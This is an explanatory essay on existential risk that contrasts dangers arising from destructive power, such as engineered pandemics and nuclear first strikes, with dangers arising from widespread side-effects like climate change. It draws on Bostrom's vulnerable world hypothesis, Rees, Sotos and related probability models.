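# Existential Risks from Destructive Power and from Negative Externalities

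## Two ways a technology can endanger humanity

Researchers in existential risk studies examine how humanity might die out or suffer a disaster from which it never recovers. The field covers natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much of its literature concerns dangers that people create with technology. These dangers can arise in two very different ways.

A technology can endanger humanity by giving a few people the power to do mass harm, or by having small harmful effects that add up across many users. Either could cause hundreds of millions of deaths. For example, a small group with laboratory training could engineer a virus that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects, then release it in a busy airport. The danger here depends on whether anyone with that power uses it, deliberately or by accident. Climate change is an example of the second kind of danger.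 If several billion people go on burning coal, oil and gas to heat their homes and get to work, the carbon dioxide could warm the climate enough to ruin harvests on several continents. This harm comes from their combined emissions, since no single car journey makes a measurable difference to the climate, and the drivers are only trying to get somewhere.

The virus is an example of destructive power, the ability a technology gives its user to cause mass harm. The fuel is an example of a negative externality, a term from economics. How much either matters to the field depends on how bad an outcome must be to count as an existential risk.

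### Existential risk and civilizational devastation

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* uses nearly the same definition, in which an existential catastrophe either extinguishes intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently blights its prospects of realizing value. Disasters that leave survivors can also qualify, such as a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed a billion people would not be existential if the survivors' descendants recovered in two centuries.

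The astronomer Martin Rees explains why people might single out existential risks in *Existential Risks*, a May 2014 paper for a conference of the pontifical academies of science and social science. He borrows a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked how much worse it would be if a disaster killed everyone rather than 90 per cent of humanity. Someone who counts only deaths will say that the difference is the remaining 10 per cent. Others find extinction incomparably worse because it also rules out the billions or trillions of people who might have lived later. A reader who gives no weight to those future people has much less reason to separate existential risks from other very large disasters.

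Bostrom uses a lower threshold, civilizational devastation, for most of his argument. He defines it as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. With a world population of 7.7 billion, the figure given in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (Rees, 2019), 15 per cent is about 1.15 billion people. Bostrom notes that this is more than double the share of humanity killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

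It makes sense to have a threshold for economic collapse as well as one for deaths, because mass death and economic collapse can each happen without the other. Rees points out that English villages kept functioning in the fourteenth century even when the Black Death halved their populations. He expects modern societies to face serious unrest as soon as patients overwhelm the hospitals, before a disease has killed even 1 per cent of the population.

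Bostrom sets the lower bar because he wants to know whether the dangers of technology could justify drastic remedies, such as far more surveillance or some form of world government. Even a disaster from which humanity could recover could justify them. A person who values living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust, whether or not anyone would survive it. Extinction easily meets this bar, but so do many events that would leave most of humanity alive. Whether those events were also existential would depend on what the survivors could rebuild.

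### Costs that fall on others

A negative externality is a harm that an activity does to people other than those who choose it, and that the choosers have no incentive to count. For example, a factory might earn its owner 100 a day from a process that gives off smoke. Fifty neighbours live downwind, and the smoke costs each of them 3 a day in medicine, spoiled washing and lost sleep, or 150 in all. The owner keeps the process running because it is profitable, even though the town as a whole, including the owner, loses 50 a day.

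A filter that stops the smoke would cost the owner 40 a day and save the neighbours 150. The town would come out 110 ahead, but the owner does not buy the filter because he would be 40 worse off. He does not want to hurt anybody, but the neighbours bear the cost of the smoke. If he had to pay them for their losses, he would fit the filter, because 40 is less than 150.

Burning fuel has the same structure on a much larger scale. Everyone who burns fuel also suffers from the warming, but only a minute part of that suffering comes from their own emissions. Many of the people harmed do not exist yet. Rees observes that the oceans take decades to adjust to a warmer atmosphere and that ice sheets take centuries to melt completely, so the people who benefit from the fuel and the people harmed by it may live in different generations. He blames slow action on climate on democracies' habit of putting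 urgent matters ahead of long-term ones and parochial matters ahead of global ones. No institution has the authority to make all the world's emitters cut their pollution, as a town council can make a factory fit a filter.

### Footprint and empowerment

In several papers and talks, Rees has drawn a distinction much like the one between the fuel and the virus. He separates humanity's collective "footprint" from the power that new technology gives small groups. The footprint is the pressure that a growing population, with growing demands for food, energy and other resources, puts on the climate and on other species. Other speakers at the 2014 conference had covered the footprint, so he focused most of his paper on threats that "rather few individuals" could bring about by misusing powerful technologies, "by error or by design".

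His evidence for the footprint is mostly quantitative. In the 2014 paper he writes that people now use 40 per cent of the world's biomass. In the 2019 lecture to the American Philosophical Society, he says that humans, cows and other domestic animals together have twenty times the biomass of wild mammals. World population had grown from about 3.5 billion to 7.7 billion in fifty years, and he cites a forecast of around 9 billion for 2050. He fears that these pressures could push the climate or the living world past "tipping points", beyond which change feeds on itself, and leave later generations a depleted planet. In another lecture, printed in the New Statesman, he calls such threats "long-term and insidious".

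On empowerment, the 2019 lecture compares the equipment needed to build an atomic bomb with the equipment needed for biotechnology. The bomb requires large, special-purpose facilities, which governments can find and regulate. Biotechnology needs only small-scale equipment that also has many legitimate uses, and some people already practise it as a hobby. Rees mentions 2012 experiments in Wisconsin and the Netherlands in which researchers found it surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus more virulent and more transmissible. He expects governments to regulate such work, but to be no better at enforcing the rules worldwide than they are with drug or tax laws.

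The phrase "by error or by design" covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Rees classifies disasters by how many people it takes to cause them, and motive hardly matters. A laboratory that carelessly lets a virus escape belongs in the same category as a terrorist who releases one, because a few people are enough in both cases. This also explains why his 2014 paper discusses the Cold War under the same heading as home-made pathogens. The superpowers were enormous, but a handful of leaders could have started a nuclear war through what he calls muddle and miscalculation.

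The abstract of a later talk, Rees (2020), in *Existential Risk*, lists three trends instead of two. It adds the interconnectedness of modern civilization, which lets a pandemic or a financial failure spread quickly around the world. This trend fits a little less well with the other two, because a long supply chain does no harm by itself but makes a shock spread further, whether the shock began with a failed harvest or a virus.

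Rees does not expect most of these disasters to cause human extinction. In the 2014 paper, he writes that the dangers he has described could set civilization back catastrophically but "wouldn't wipe us all out", and so are not strictly existential. In an Undark interview, *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, he calls the extinction of the species "most unlikely" just before he sets out his two kinds of concern. These are one scientist's judgements, not based on a model, and they apply to threats that people can already describe. Rees qualifies them in the 2014 paper, where he also writes that there are "zero grounds for confidence" that humanity can survive the worst that future technologies could bring.

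The worry that technology had outgrown the planet is older than Rees's work. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine in June 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that industrial societies were "running out of room". Earlier generations had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory, but its effects were now reaching the size of the Earth, leaving nowhere further to spread. Von Neumann was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and nuclear war was his most pressing example. He thought weapons had become so fast and powerful that even a minor invention could decide a war before the other side could devise a defence.

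In an early remark on global warming, von Neumann's essay says that carbon dioxide from coal and oil may already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He does not treat this side effect as a danger. He cites it, along with the cooling that volcanic dust can cause, as a sign that people could learn to control the climate, and so sees it as another source of power. Deliberate control alarms him, because any insight good enough for improving the weather would also serve for "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". An editor's note that *Fortune* has since placed above his text therefore gives him slightly too much credit when it names the atomic bomb and climate change as the great technological questions of his day.

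His more lasting point is that useful and dangerous techniques are usually the same or closely related. He concluded that banning particular inventions would not work, and that "for progress there is no cure".

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper makes this old worry precise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because nobody knows how to un-invent a technology. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, so a scientific idea, an ideology or a way of organizing people could also be a black ball.

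Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He does find partial precedents. European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, though those peoples had not invented them. On Jared Diamond's account, the inhabitants of Easter Island cut down their forests and their environment then collapsed. If so, a society's environmental footprint destroyed it, on the scale of one island.

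The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's precise version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...". Devastation means, as above, the death of 15 per cent of humanity or something equally bad. Bostrom mentions a stronger version that replaces devastation with existential catastrophe, but does not build his argument on it.

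The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, least of all when states believe that their vital security interests are at stake.
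- Diverse motivations. Among the world's many people and states, a large number act substantially from perceived self-interest, for money, power, status, comfort or convenience. A few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few "the apocalyptic residual".

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom adds a second layer of anarchy, within states, where murders still happen even though every well-run state tries to prevent them. Societies can live with that failure rate while a murderer can kill only a few people, but it would be ruinous if each murderer could destroy a city.

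The virus and the fuel are dangerous because of different weaknesses in this world order. Weak policing allows a very small number of people with extreme motives to release the virus. Emissions result from ordinary self-interest and go unchecked because global governance is weak, so even perfect policing of terrorists would not reduce them. Bostrom's typology reflects these differences. In a Type-1 vulnerability, small groups can cause mass destruction. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have incentives to devastate civilization. In Type-2b, a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation.

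Civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true. A vulnerability can close, for instance when someone invents an affordable defence, and a world that has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic condition may survive a black ball. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

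The safe record so far is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, because it covers only the inventions people have already made, while the hypothesis is about some later level of technology, with no date specified. For the same reason, no number of decades without catastrophe could refute it while invention continues. Bostrom offers the hypothesis mainly to bring neglected considerations to light, and says they would need much further analysis before they could settle any policy question.

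## Danger from destructive power

Atomic bombs are hard to build, but physicists could not have known that before they understood how such a bomb would work. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had been easy to build. This thought experiment, which he calls "easy nukes", is his main example of a black ball.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are so difficult and expensive to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever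 had one.

Bostrom supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard realizes this and wants to keep it secret, but he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject without explaining why, and anyone he tells might pass it on. With Albert Einstein's help he convinces President Roosevelt of the danger, as he did in reality, and the government closes the university physics departments. The dismissed physicists have time to think about what the secret is, and some of them work it out and tell their friends or publish it in protest. Even if no American talks, scientists in other countries make the same discovery.

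Governments then try to get rid of the ingredients by banning the manufacture of glass and confiscating batteries, but old glass lies all over the landscape and some people have hidden their batteries. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities. In the better of Bostrom's two endings, the survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity, under a police force that relies on informers, house raids and executions on the spot. In the worse ending, societies break up into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. The danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

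Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make the devastation of civilization extremely likely. The story differs from the real world only in how hard the bomb is to make. Human nature and the political institutions of the 1930s stay the same, and they are not enough to prevent the disaster.

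### Ease of use and harm per attack

The more harm a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still leave civilization vulnerable. Bostrom shows this trade-off by varying the difficulty and the damage separately.

If anybody could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilization would clearly be vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction, so this scenario may not quite qualify as a Type-1 vulnerability, although well-resourced terrorist organizations would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people also need a year, but they make a biological agent that can kill billions when released at a single point. He expects somebody would destroy civilization within a few years in this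 scenario.

Some rough arithmetic shows why the same amount of work has such different results. Civilizational devastation, measured in deaths, means about 1.15 billion people. If each attack kills a million, it takes about 1,150 attacks to reach that number. If each kills ten million, it takes about 115, and one release of a sufficiently deadly virus could do it alone. (The economic half of Bostrom's threshold might come sooner, since the loss of a few dozen large cities would badly damage world trade.)

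The attackers in "easy nukes" do not need to know about each other. Even if each bomb were simple to make, one person who wanted to devastate civilization would find it very difficult to build hundreds of them and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people, each with a grudge against one city, could do the same damage without a shared plan.

### The arithmetic of many hands

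The expected number of attacks is N × p, where N is the number of people who have the means to attack and p is the chance that any one of them does. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N, because (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people refrain.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat of punishment would deter. If the rate were one in a million and everyone in a world of 7.7 billion had the means to attack, there would be 7,700 attackers. The table gives the number of attackers if fewer people had the means, and if members of the residual were a hundred times rarer.

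| People with the means (N) | Expected attacks and chance of at least one, if p is one in a million | The same, if p is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01; 1% | 0.0001; 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1; 63% | 0.01; 1% |
| 100 million | 100; almost 100% | 1; 63% |
| 7.7 billion | 7,700; almost 100% | 77; almost 100% |

When p, the chance that any one person would attack, is small, the chance of an attack depends almost entirely on p multiplied by N, the number of people with access to the technology. If a hundred times as many people get access, the risk therefore stays about the same even if each person becomes a hundred times less likely to attack. If one person in a million would attack, there is about a 1% chance that a group of 10,000 trained specialists includes an attacker, but among 100 million users someone would almost certainly be willing to carry out even "moderately easy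 bio-doom".

The same formula explains why Szilard could not have kept his secret. If 1,000 physicists know it and each has a 1 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that all keep quiet is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Bostrom calls a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". In his version, many people share goals but judge a risky step differently, and the person whose judgement is most mistaken may take that step and so decide for everyone.

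Nobody has measured p. Bostrom argues that it is above zero because people vary so much that some small fraction of humanity would choose almost any action, however reckless or immoral. He lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as possible motives, and notes that some of these already lead hackers to attack city services. He adds that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a city's computers. The assumption that people act independently is also doubtful, because the destruction of one city would give other people the idea and so raise p.

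### How long a civilization might last

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, has used this kind of arithmetic to estimate the lifetime of a technical civilization. He was partly interested in why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations in the galaxy. One possible explanation is that they tend to destroy themselves soon after they learn to engineer living things. The model in Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, has two parameters. E is the number of people, groups or states that control some means of ending civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them triggers it in a given year, on purpose or by mistake. The chance that the civilization still exists after y years is

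C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

This is the earlier formula for the chance that nobody attacks, with Ey in place of N. Ten people who have the weapon for a hundred years create as much exposure as a thousand people who have it for one. To find the median lifetime, Sotos sets C(y) to one half and solves for y. When P is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − P is almost exactly −P, so the answer simplifies to

median lifetime ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

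If a million people could end civilization and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so each year, the median lifetime of such a civilization would be about 700 years. The cumulative risk would reach 1 per cent after about ten years. One such civilization in 10^24 would survive for 56,000 years, which is why Sotos thinks biotechnology could explain why we have not detected other civilizations in the galaxy.

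To estimate E for the Earth, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The articles listed more than 1.5 million different author names, almost 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people actually engineer organisms today, but regards the authors as a pool of people who could learn to use some future technique.

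He concludes that the median survival time of human civilization is "decades to centuries", even under optimistic assumptions about psychology. That range depends heavily on P, which is not based on data. With 180,000 capable people, a P of one in ten million gives a median of about 39 years, while one in a billion gives almost 3,900. The model is more useful for estimating how low P must be for civilization to last a given time than for predicting how long it will last.

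Some simplifications in Sotos's model make the future look too safe. He holds E, the number of capable people, constant, but if it grew by 1 per cent a year, a median lifetime of 600 years would shrink to about 190. He also gives everyone the same P, although a single person who learned the technique in order to use it would have a P of 1 and reduce the civilization's lifetime to almost nothing. Other simplifications make the future look too dangerous, because he assumes that every attempt succeeds and that near misses never make people more careful.

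The model also assumes that the first attack ends civilization. An earlier model, which J. Cooper published in 2013 and Sotos generalizes, lets humanity survive many attacks. Cooper imagined ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population on average. The population grows by 2 per cent a year between attacks. He found that the number of survivors took an average of 8,000 years to fall below 4,000, his threshold for extinction. This result is less hopeful than it sounds next to Sotos's, because ten billion people would suffer about a thousand attacks in the first year at that rate. For nearly all of the 8,000 years, the survivors would have to be a small remnant with few attackers among them. The population would have passed Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent almost at once.

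For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median lifetime of a thousand years would then require each leader's P to be no higher than about one in 2,900 a year. Rees recalls that President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis alone at "between one in three and evens". When only two people can end civilization, the risk depends much more on their reasons to attack than on whether one human in a million is a fanatic.

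### Power in a few hands

Bostrom calls this danger a Type-2a vulnerability. A few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization, and in the semi-anarchic default condition they have reasons to do it. His example is a "safe first strike", in which a state that launches its nuclear weapons first can destroy the other side's before they are used. The harm can also be a risk externality, a chance of disaster that one actor imposes on everybody else.

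The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. Nuclear strategists widely believe that a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after a surprise attack, kept the two countries fairly stable. Both had this ability by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans put much more emphasis on striking first in a crisis. Submarines were especially useful for retaliation because an attacker was very unlikely to find and sink all of them at once. Among the alternatives, keeping bombers permanently in the air was expensive and made accidents more likely, and a very large force of missiles in hardened silos would have threatened the other side with a first strike.

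A simple game shows why a secure second strike calms a crisis. Two states must each decide whether to wait or strike. The numbers below are invented and give one state's loss in each outcome. The other state's losses are the same with the roles reversed.

| What happens | Loss if both have a secure second strike | Loss if neither has one |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| It strikes and the other waits | 90 | 10 |
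| It waits and the other strikes | 100 | 100 |
| Both strike at once | 100 | 60 |

In the middle column, a state that strikes first still loses 90 because the other side retaliates. Waiting is therefore better unless the state is completely certain that an attack is coming, and even then striking gains it nothing. In the right-hand column, a first strike destroys most of the weapons the other side could use to retaliate, so the attacker loses only 10.

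Both states would still prefer peace, since a loss of 0 is better than a loss of 10, but neither can be sure that the other will not strike. If q is the chance that the other side is about to strike, waiting has an expected loss of 100q, and striking has an expected loss of 10(1 − q) + 60q, or 10 + 50q. Striking is the better choice when q exceeds 20 per cent. Each government also knows that the other is doing the same calculation, which gives it more reason to fear an attack. War could therefore start even if both governments wanted to avoid it.

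Bostrom describes several changes in technology that would have moved the Cold War towards the right-hand column. Navies might have found an easy way to track submarines. A nuclear explosion might have destroyed other nuclear weapons over a wider area, so one attacking warhead could eliminate several on the ground. If missile launches had also been very hard to detect, neither side could have planned to fire its missiles on warning of an attack. Bostrom also quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who believed that for part of the Cold War the Americans knew where every Soviet submarine was, and he cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and data processing now threaten deterrence, particularly for states with small arsenals.

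He also considers a world in which conquest is profitable. If the attacker in the right-hand column seized resources worth 30, its loss of 10 would become a gain of 20, and it would want to strike even if certain that the other side would wait. Some scholars of international relations think modern economies have made conquest much less profitable and that this has helped keep the peace. A technology that made land or raw materials more valuable again could make conquest more profitable and weaken this reason for peace.

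Scholars disagree about how dangerous the real Cold War was. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a record of near misses, that puts the chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50 per cent, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believe the probability of war was always very low. The case for Type-2a does not depend on who is right, because even someone who agrees with Waltz about the arsenals that existed could accept that less secure arsenals would have been more dangerous.

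A greater advantage for attackers does not always make states worse off, however. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. The states do best when defenders have a large advantage. They do worst when attackers have an intermediate one, because they must then spend heavily on deterrence and the wars that break out are large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller and quicker, and the states lose less in it. This would be little comfort if a country could safely launch a nuclear first strike, since it would lose less in a quick war but the other country would still be destroyed.

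### Who would use such a weapon

Both parts of Bostrom's argument assume that somebody with the power to devastate civilization would use it. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, argues that researchers have spent too much time on the weapons and too little on the people who might use them. Torres compares two worlds. In world A, almost everybody has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the planet, but the inhabitants are peaceniks. In world B, there is only one such weapon and only a quarter of the population can access it, but the inhabitants are psychopaths. World B seems safer only if we ignore who lives there.

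Most terrorists would not want to end the world, because their aims require it to go on existing. The Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and the Islamic State could not rule the Middle East after destroying it. Rees similarly argues that a group with well-defined political aims is unlikely to release a pathogen, because the effects are so hard to predict, but that unpredictability would not stop an "eco-fanatic" who thought there were too many people on the planet.

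Torres lists others who might not be put off. Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved. Some people who commit massacres want to kill as many others as they can before they die. Negative utilitarians, who think morality consists in minimizing suffering, may conclude that painlessly ending all life would be right, although few if any have tried to act on it. People with different motives would also choose different weapons. A negative utilitarian would want something likely to kill everyone, since a plague that left half of humanity alive and grieving would increase suffering. An anarchist such as Ted Kaczynski, who wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not seek human extinction, might prefer such a plague because it would leave survivors.

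This means that p differs from weapon to weapon, so applying Bostrom's one in a million to every technology will overestimate the danger from some and underestimate it from others. Torres's argument gives less reason to lower estimates of the danger from states. Torres considers a rational government unlikely to start an all-out nuclear war, because the resulting nuclear winter would harm its own people too. But a rational government can still attack out of fear, as in the game above, and Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter.

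The number of people with extreme motives can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and warns against treating it as a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarianism creates a significant fraction of the residual's members. He takes the idea from a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, governments could shrink the residual by opposing totalitarian movements, but might enlarge it by introducing the kind of mass surveillance that Bostrom considers as a defence. Because the example is fictional, it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be.

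Bostrom had already given a reason to expect only a modest benefit from halving the number of attackers. Suppose researchers discover a dangerous new technology but do not yet know whether it would take one attacker, ten, or thousands to devastate civilization. He suggests treating each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, and a factor of two covers only about 0.3 of one tenfold range. Halving therefore removes about 10 per cent of the risk if the uncertainty covers three such ranges, and about 5 per cent if it covers six. Bostrom's own estimate is also 5 or 10 per cent.

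People can also cause a catastrophe by accident. Torres imagines 500 people who each have access to a "doomsday button", with a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. If instead the only danger were the one person in a million who would press the button on purpose, the chance that the 500 included such a person would be about one in 2,000. The 1 per cent is made up, but careful people plausibly make mistakes far more often than they attempt mass murder. A technology restricted to a few hundred well-vetted specialists could therefore still be very dangerous.

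### The record so far

Bostrom gives al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect, as examples of groups that would probably have used weapons of mass destruction. Both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The sect had also tried to make biological weapons, but failed to kill anybody with them. Its history is good evidence that an organized group can want to kill on a very large scale. It is also evidence that money and determination were not enough to do so in the 1990s, so a formula that counts everybody with such motives as a successful attacker will overestimate the danger.

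Other deliberate biological attacks have also killed few people. Followers of the guru Rajneesh made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 but killed no one. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five. On this short record, accidents have been more dangerous than attacks. An anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons facility killed 66, and Sotos notes that a strain of influenza preserved in a laboratory caused a worldwide pandemic in the 1970s.

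In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says there is so little terrorism because most people do not want to commit any. The article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI systems will supply the missing expertise to malicious people of average ability. In the earlier arithmetic, this would raise N sharply while p stayed the same. The article acknowledges that the evidence for such warnings is limited and that specialists still disagree about how much difference AI makes.

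In 2017 Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. "Casualties" was meant to include people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died.

One argument against Rees was that, as the record above shows, nothing so extreme had happened before, so it was unlikely to happen in any particular period of a few years. Another was that if many people were eager for senseless destruction, every city would suffer bombings and sabotage daily, which does not happen. The second argument is a good reason to think p is small, but it does not show that p is below one in a million. If p were one in a million, a city of ten million would contain only ten such people, far too few to cause daily attacks.

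The Covid-19 pandemic began during the period of the bet and caused well over a million casualties. Rees had won if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but not if people caught it from animals. The virus's origin was still uncertain in June 2021, and in *Wagering on catastrophe*, Rees (2021) considered whether it was time to decide a winner. In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, predicted that Rees would pay but thought this would be the wrong result.

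Rees lost the bet. Pinker explains in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that the two men had not expected the cause of such an event to be so uncertain and had agreed no detailed rules for settling the question. They accepted that proof of a laboratory origin would mean a win for Rees, but that the early scientific consensus for an animal origin was not convincing enough to end the bet. They waited until the forecasting site Metaculus set up a question about the origin of the virus, with its own criterion and deadline, and used its result. Pinker accepts that his victory does not resolve the scientific question. *Open Thread 446*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as two years earlier.

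The result is weak evidence of how dangerous biotechnology is, even if the virus did come from animals. If an event like the one Rees predicted had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, which would be alarmingly high, there would still be a 73 per cent chance of three years passing without one. A proven laboratory leak would have supported Rees's view that a few people can cause a global disaster by mistake, but it would not have shown how many people would cause one deliberately.

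### Whether defence catches up

The remaining hope is that defences improve along with weapons. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attackers and defenders both spend more. They measure the balance by how much an attacker must spend to expect a given level of success against a given defence. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defence and $6 million to beat a $2 million defence, growth has favoured neither side. If the attacker instead needs $8 million to beat the $2 million defence, growth has favoured the defender.

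In models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth in spending helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. At low levels, attackers can find gaps that the defender has not covered. As spending rises, the defender eventually covers almost everything. A wall along half of a border is little use if an army can walk round the end, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line failed in the Second World War partly because it did not cover the frontier with Belgium, and cost was a significant reason for leaving the gap.

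In a simplified model of a cyberattack, the advantage shifts to the attacker and then back to the defender as both sides improve. A program has ten flaws, and the attacker gets in by finding at least one that the defender has missed. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of finding any particular flaw, the attacker succeeds just under 10 per cent of the time. If both improve to 50 per cent, the attacker succeeds 94 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, the figure drops back to just under 10 per cent. In a world where both sides had just reached the 50 per cent level, defence would look hopeless, even though more effort by both would make that world safer.

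Garfinkel and Dafoe raise the question of biological weapons and biosecurity, but their models of invasions and software do not establish whether defence would catch up with biological attacks. Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that it would. Each new pathogen may need its own countermeasure. If a million attacks are possible and each defence takes a year to develop, defenders could stay behind for a million years. They must also detect an outbreak, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold. Even a perfect vaccine is useless if governments decide too late to use it. Sotos calls these considerations speculative, and in his example of a million attacks he assumes that no single defence works against many pathogens. Better air filtration might work against many, because it can remove viruses from the air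 without identifying them.

Even a good defence may not be enough against a very destructive weapon. If 7,700 people tried to attack and defenders stopped 99 per cent of them, 77 would succeed. The world might survive that many small bombs in the "moderately easy nukes" scenario, but a single success would ruin it in "moderately easy bio-doom". To bring the chance of any success below about 1 per cent, defenders would have to stop all but one in 770,000 attacks. This is why Bostrom looks to preventive policing for protection against the worst Type-1 vulnerabilities.

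For nuclear weapons, better defence could even increase the danger. Garfinkel and Dafoe think their pattern, in which the defender eventually gains the advantage, is unlikely to hold for missile defence. If it did, a state could strike first, destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest. Its expected loss would fall from 90 (the table's middle column) towards 10 (the right-hand column). The rival would have good reason to strike before the defence was ready.

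## Danger from side-effects such as pollution and depletion

People could also devastate civilization without attacking anyone, and without any of them having the power to destroy even one city, if a great many of them had an incentive to do something slightly harmful. Bostrom calls this a Type-2b vulnerability.

For side-effects such as pollution and depletion to cause disaster, the harmful action must appeal to ordinary people, usually because it saves them money or trouble. Global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive a car or cut down a tree chose to do so. The number of fanatics therefore hardly matters, unlike in a Type-1 vulnerability, where disaster can follow if one person in a million wants it.

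### Worse global warming

Bostrom's main example is a version of climate change much more dangerous than the real one. When he wrote in 2019, typical forecasts put the warming between 2000 and 2100 at 3 to 4.5°C if nobody did much to cut emissions. He expected this to harm human welfare overall, but he imagines several ways in which the facts could have been worse:

- The climate might have been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that temperatures rose by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3.
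- Fossil fuels might have been more plentiful and cheaper to extract, so that people burned more of them.
- Clean energy might have been more expensive and harder to develop.
- Greenhouse gases might have built up for a long time with little visible effect, after which temperatures shot up.

He adds that warming might threaten civilization only if geoengineering, deliberately cooling the planet, were also impossible. As in "easy nukes", he changes only the physical facts, not human nature.

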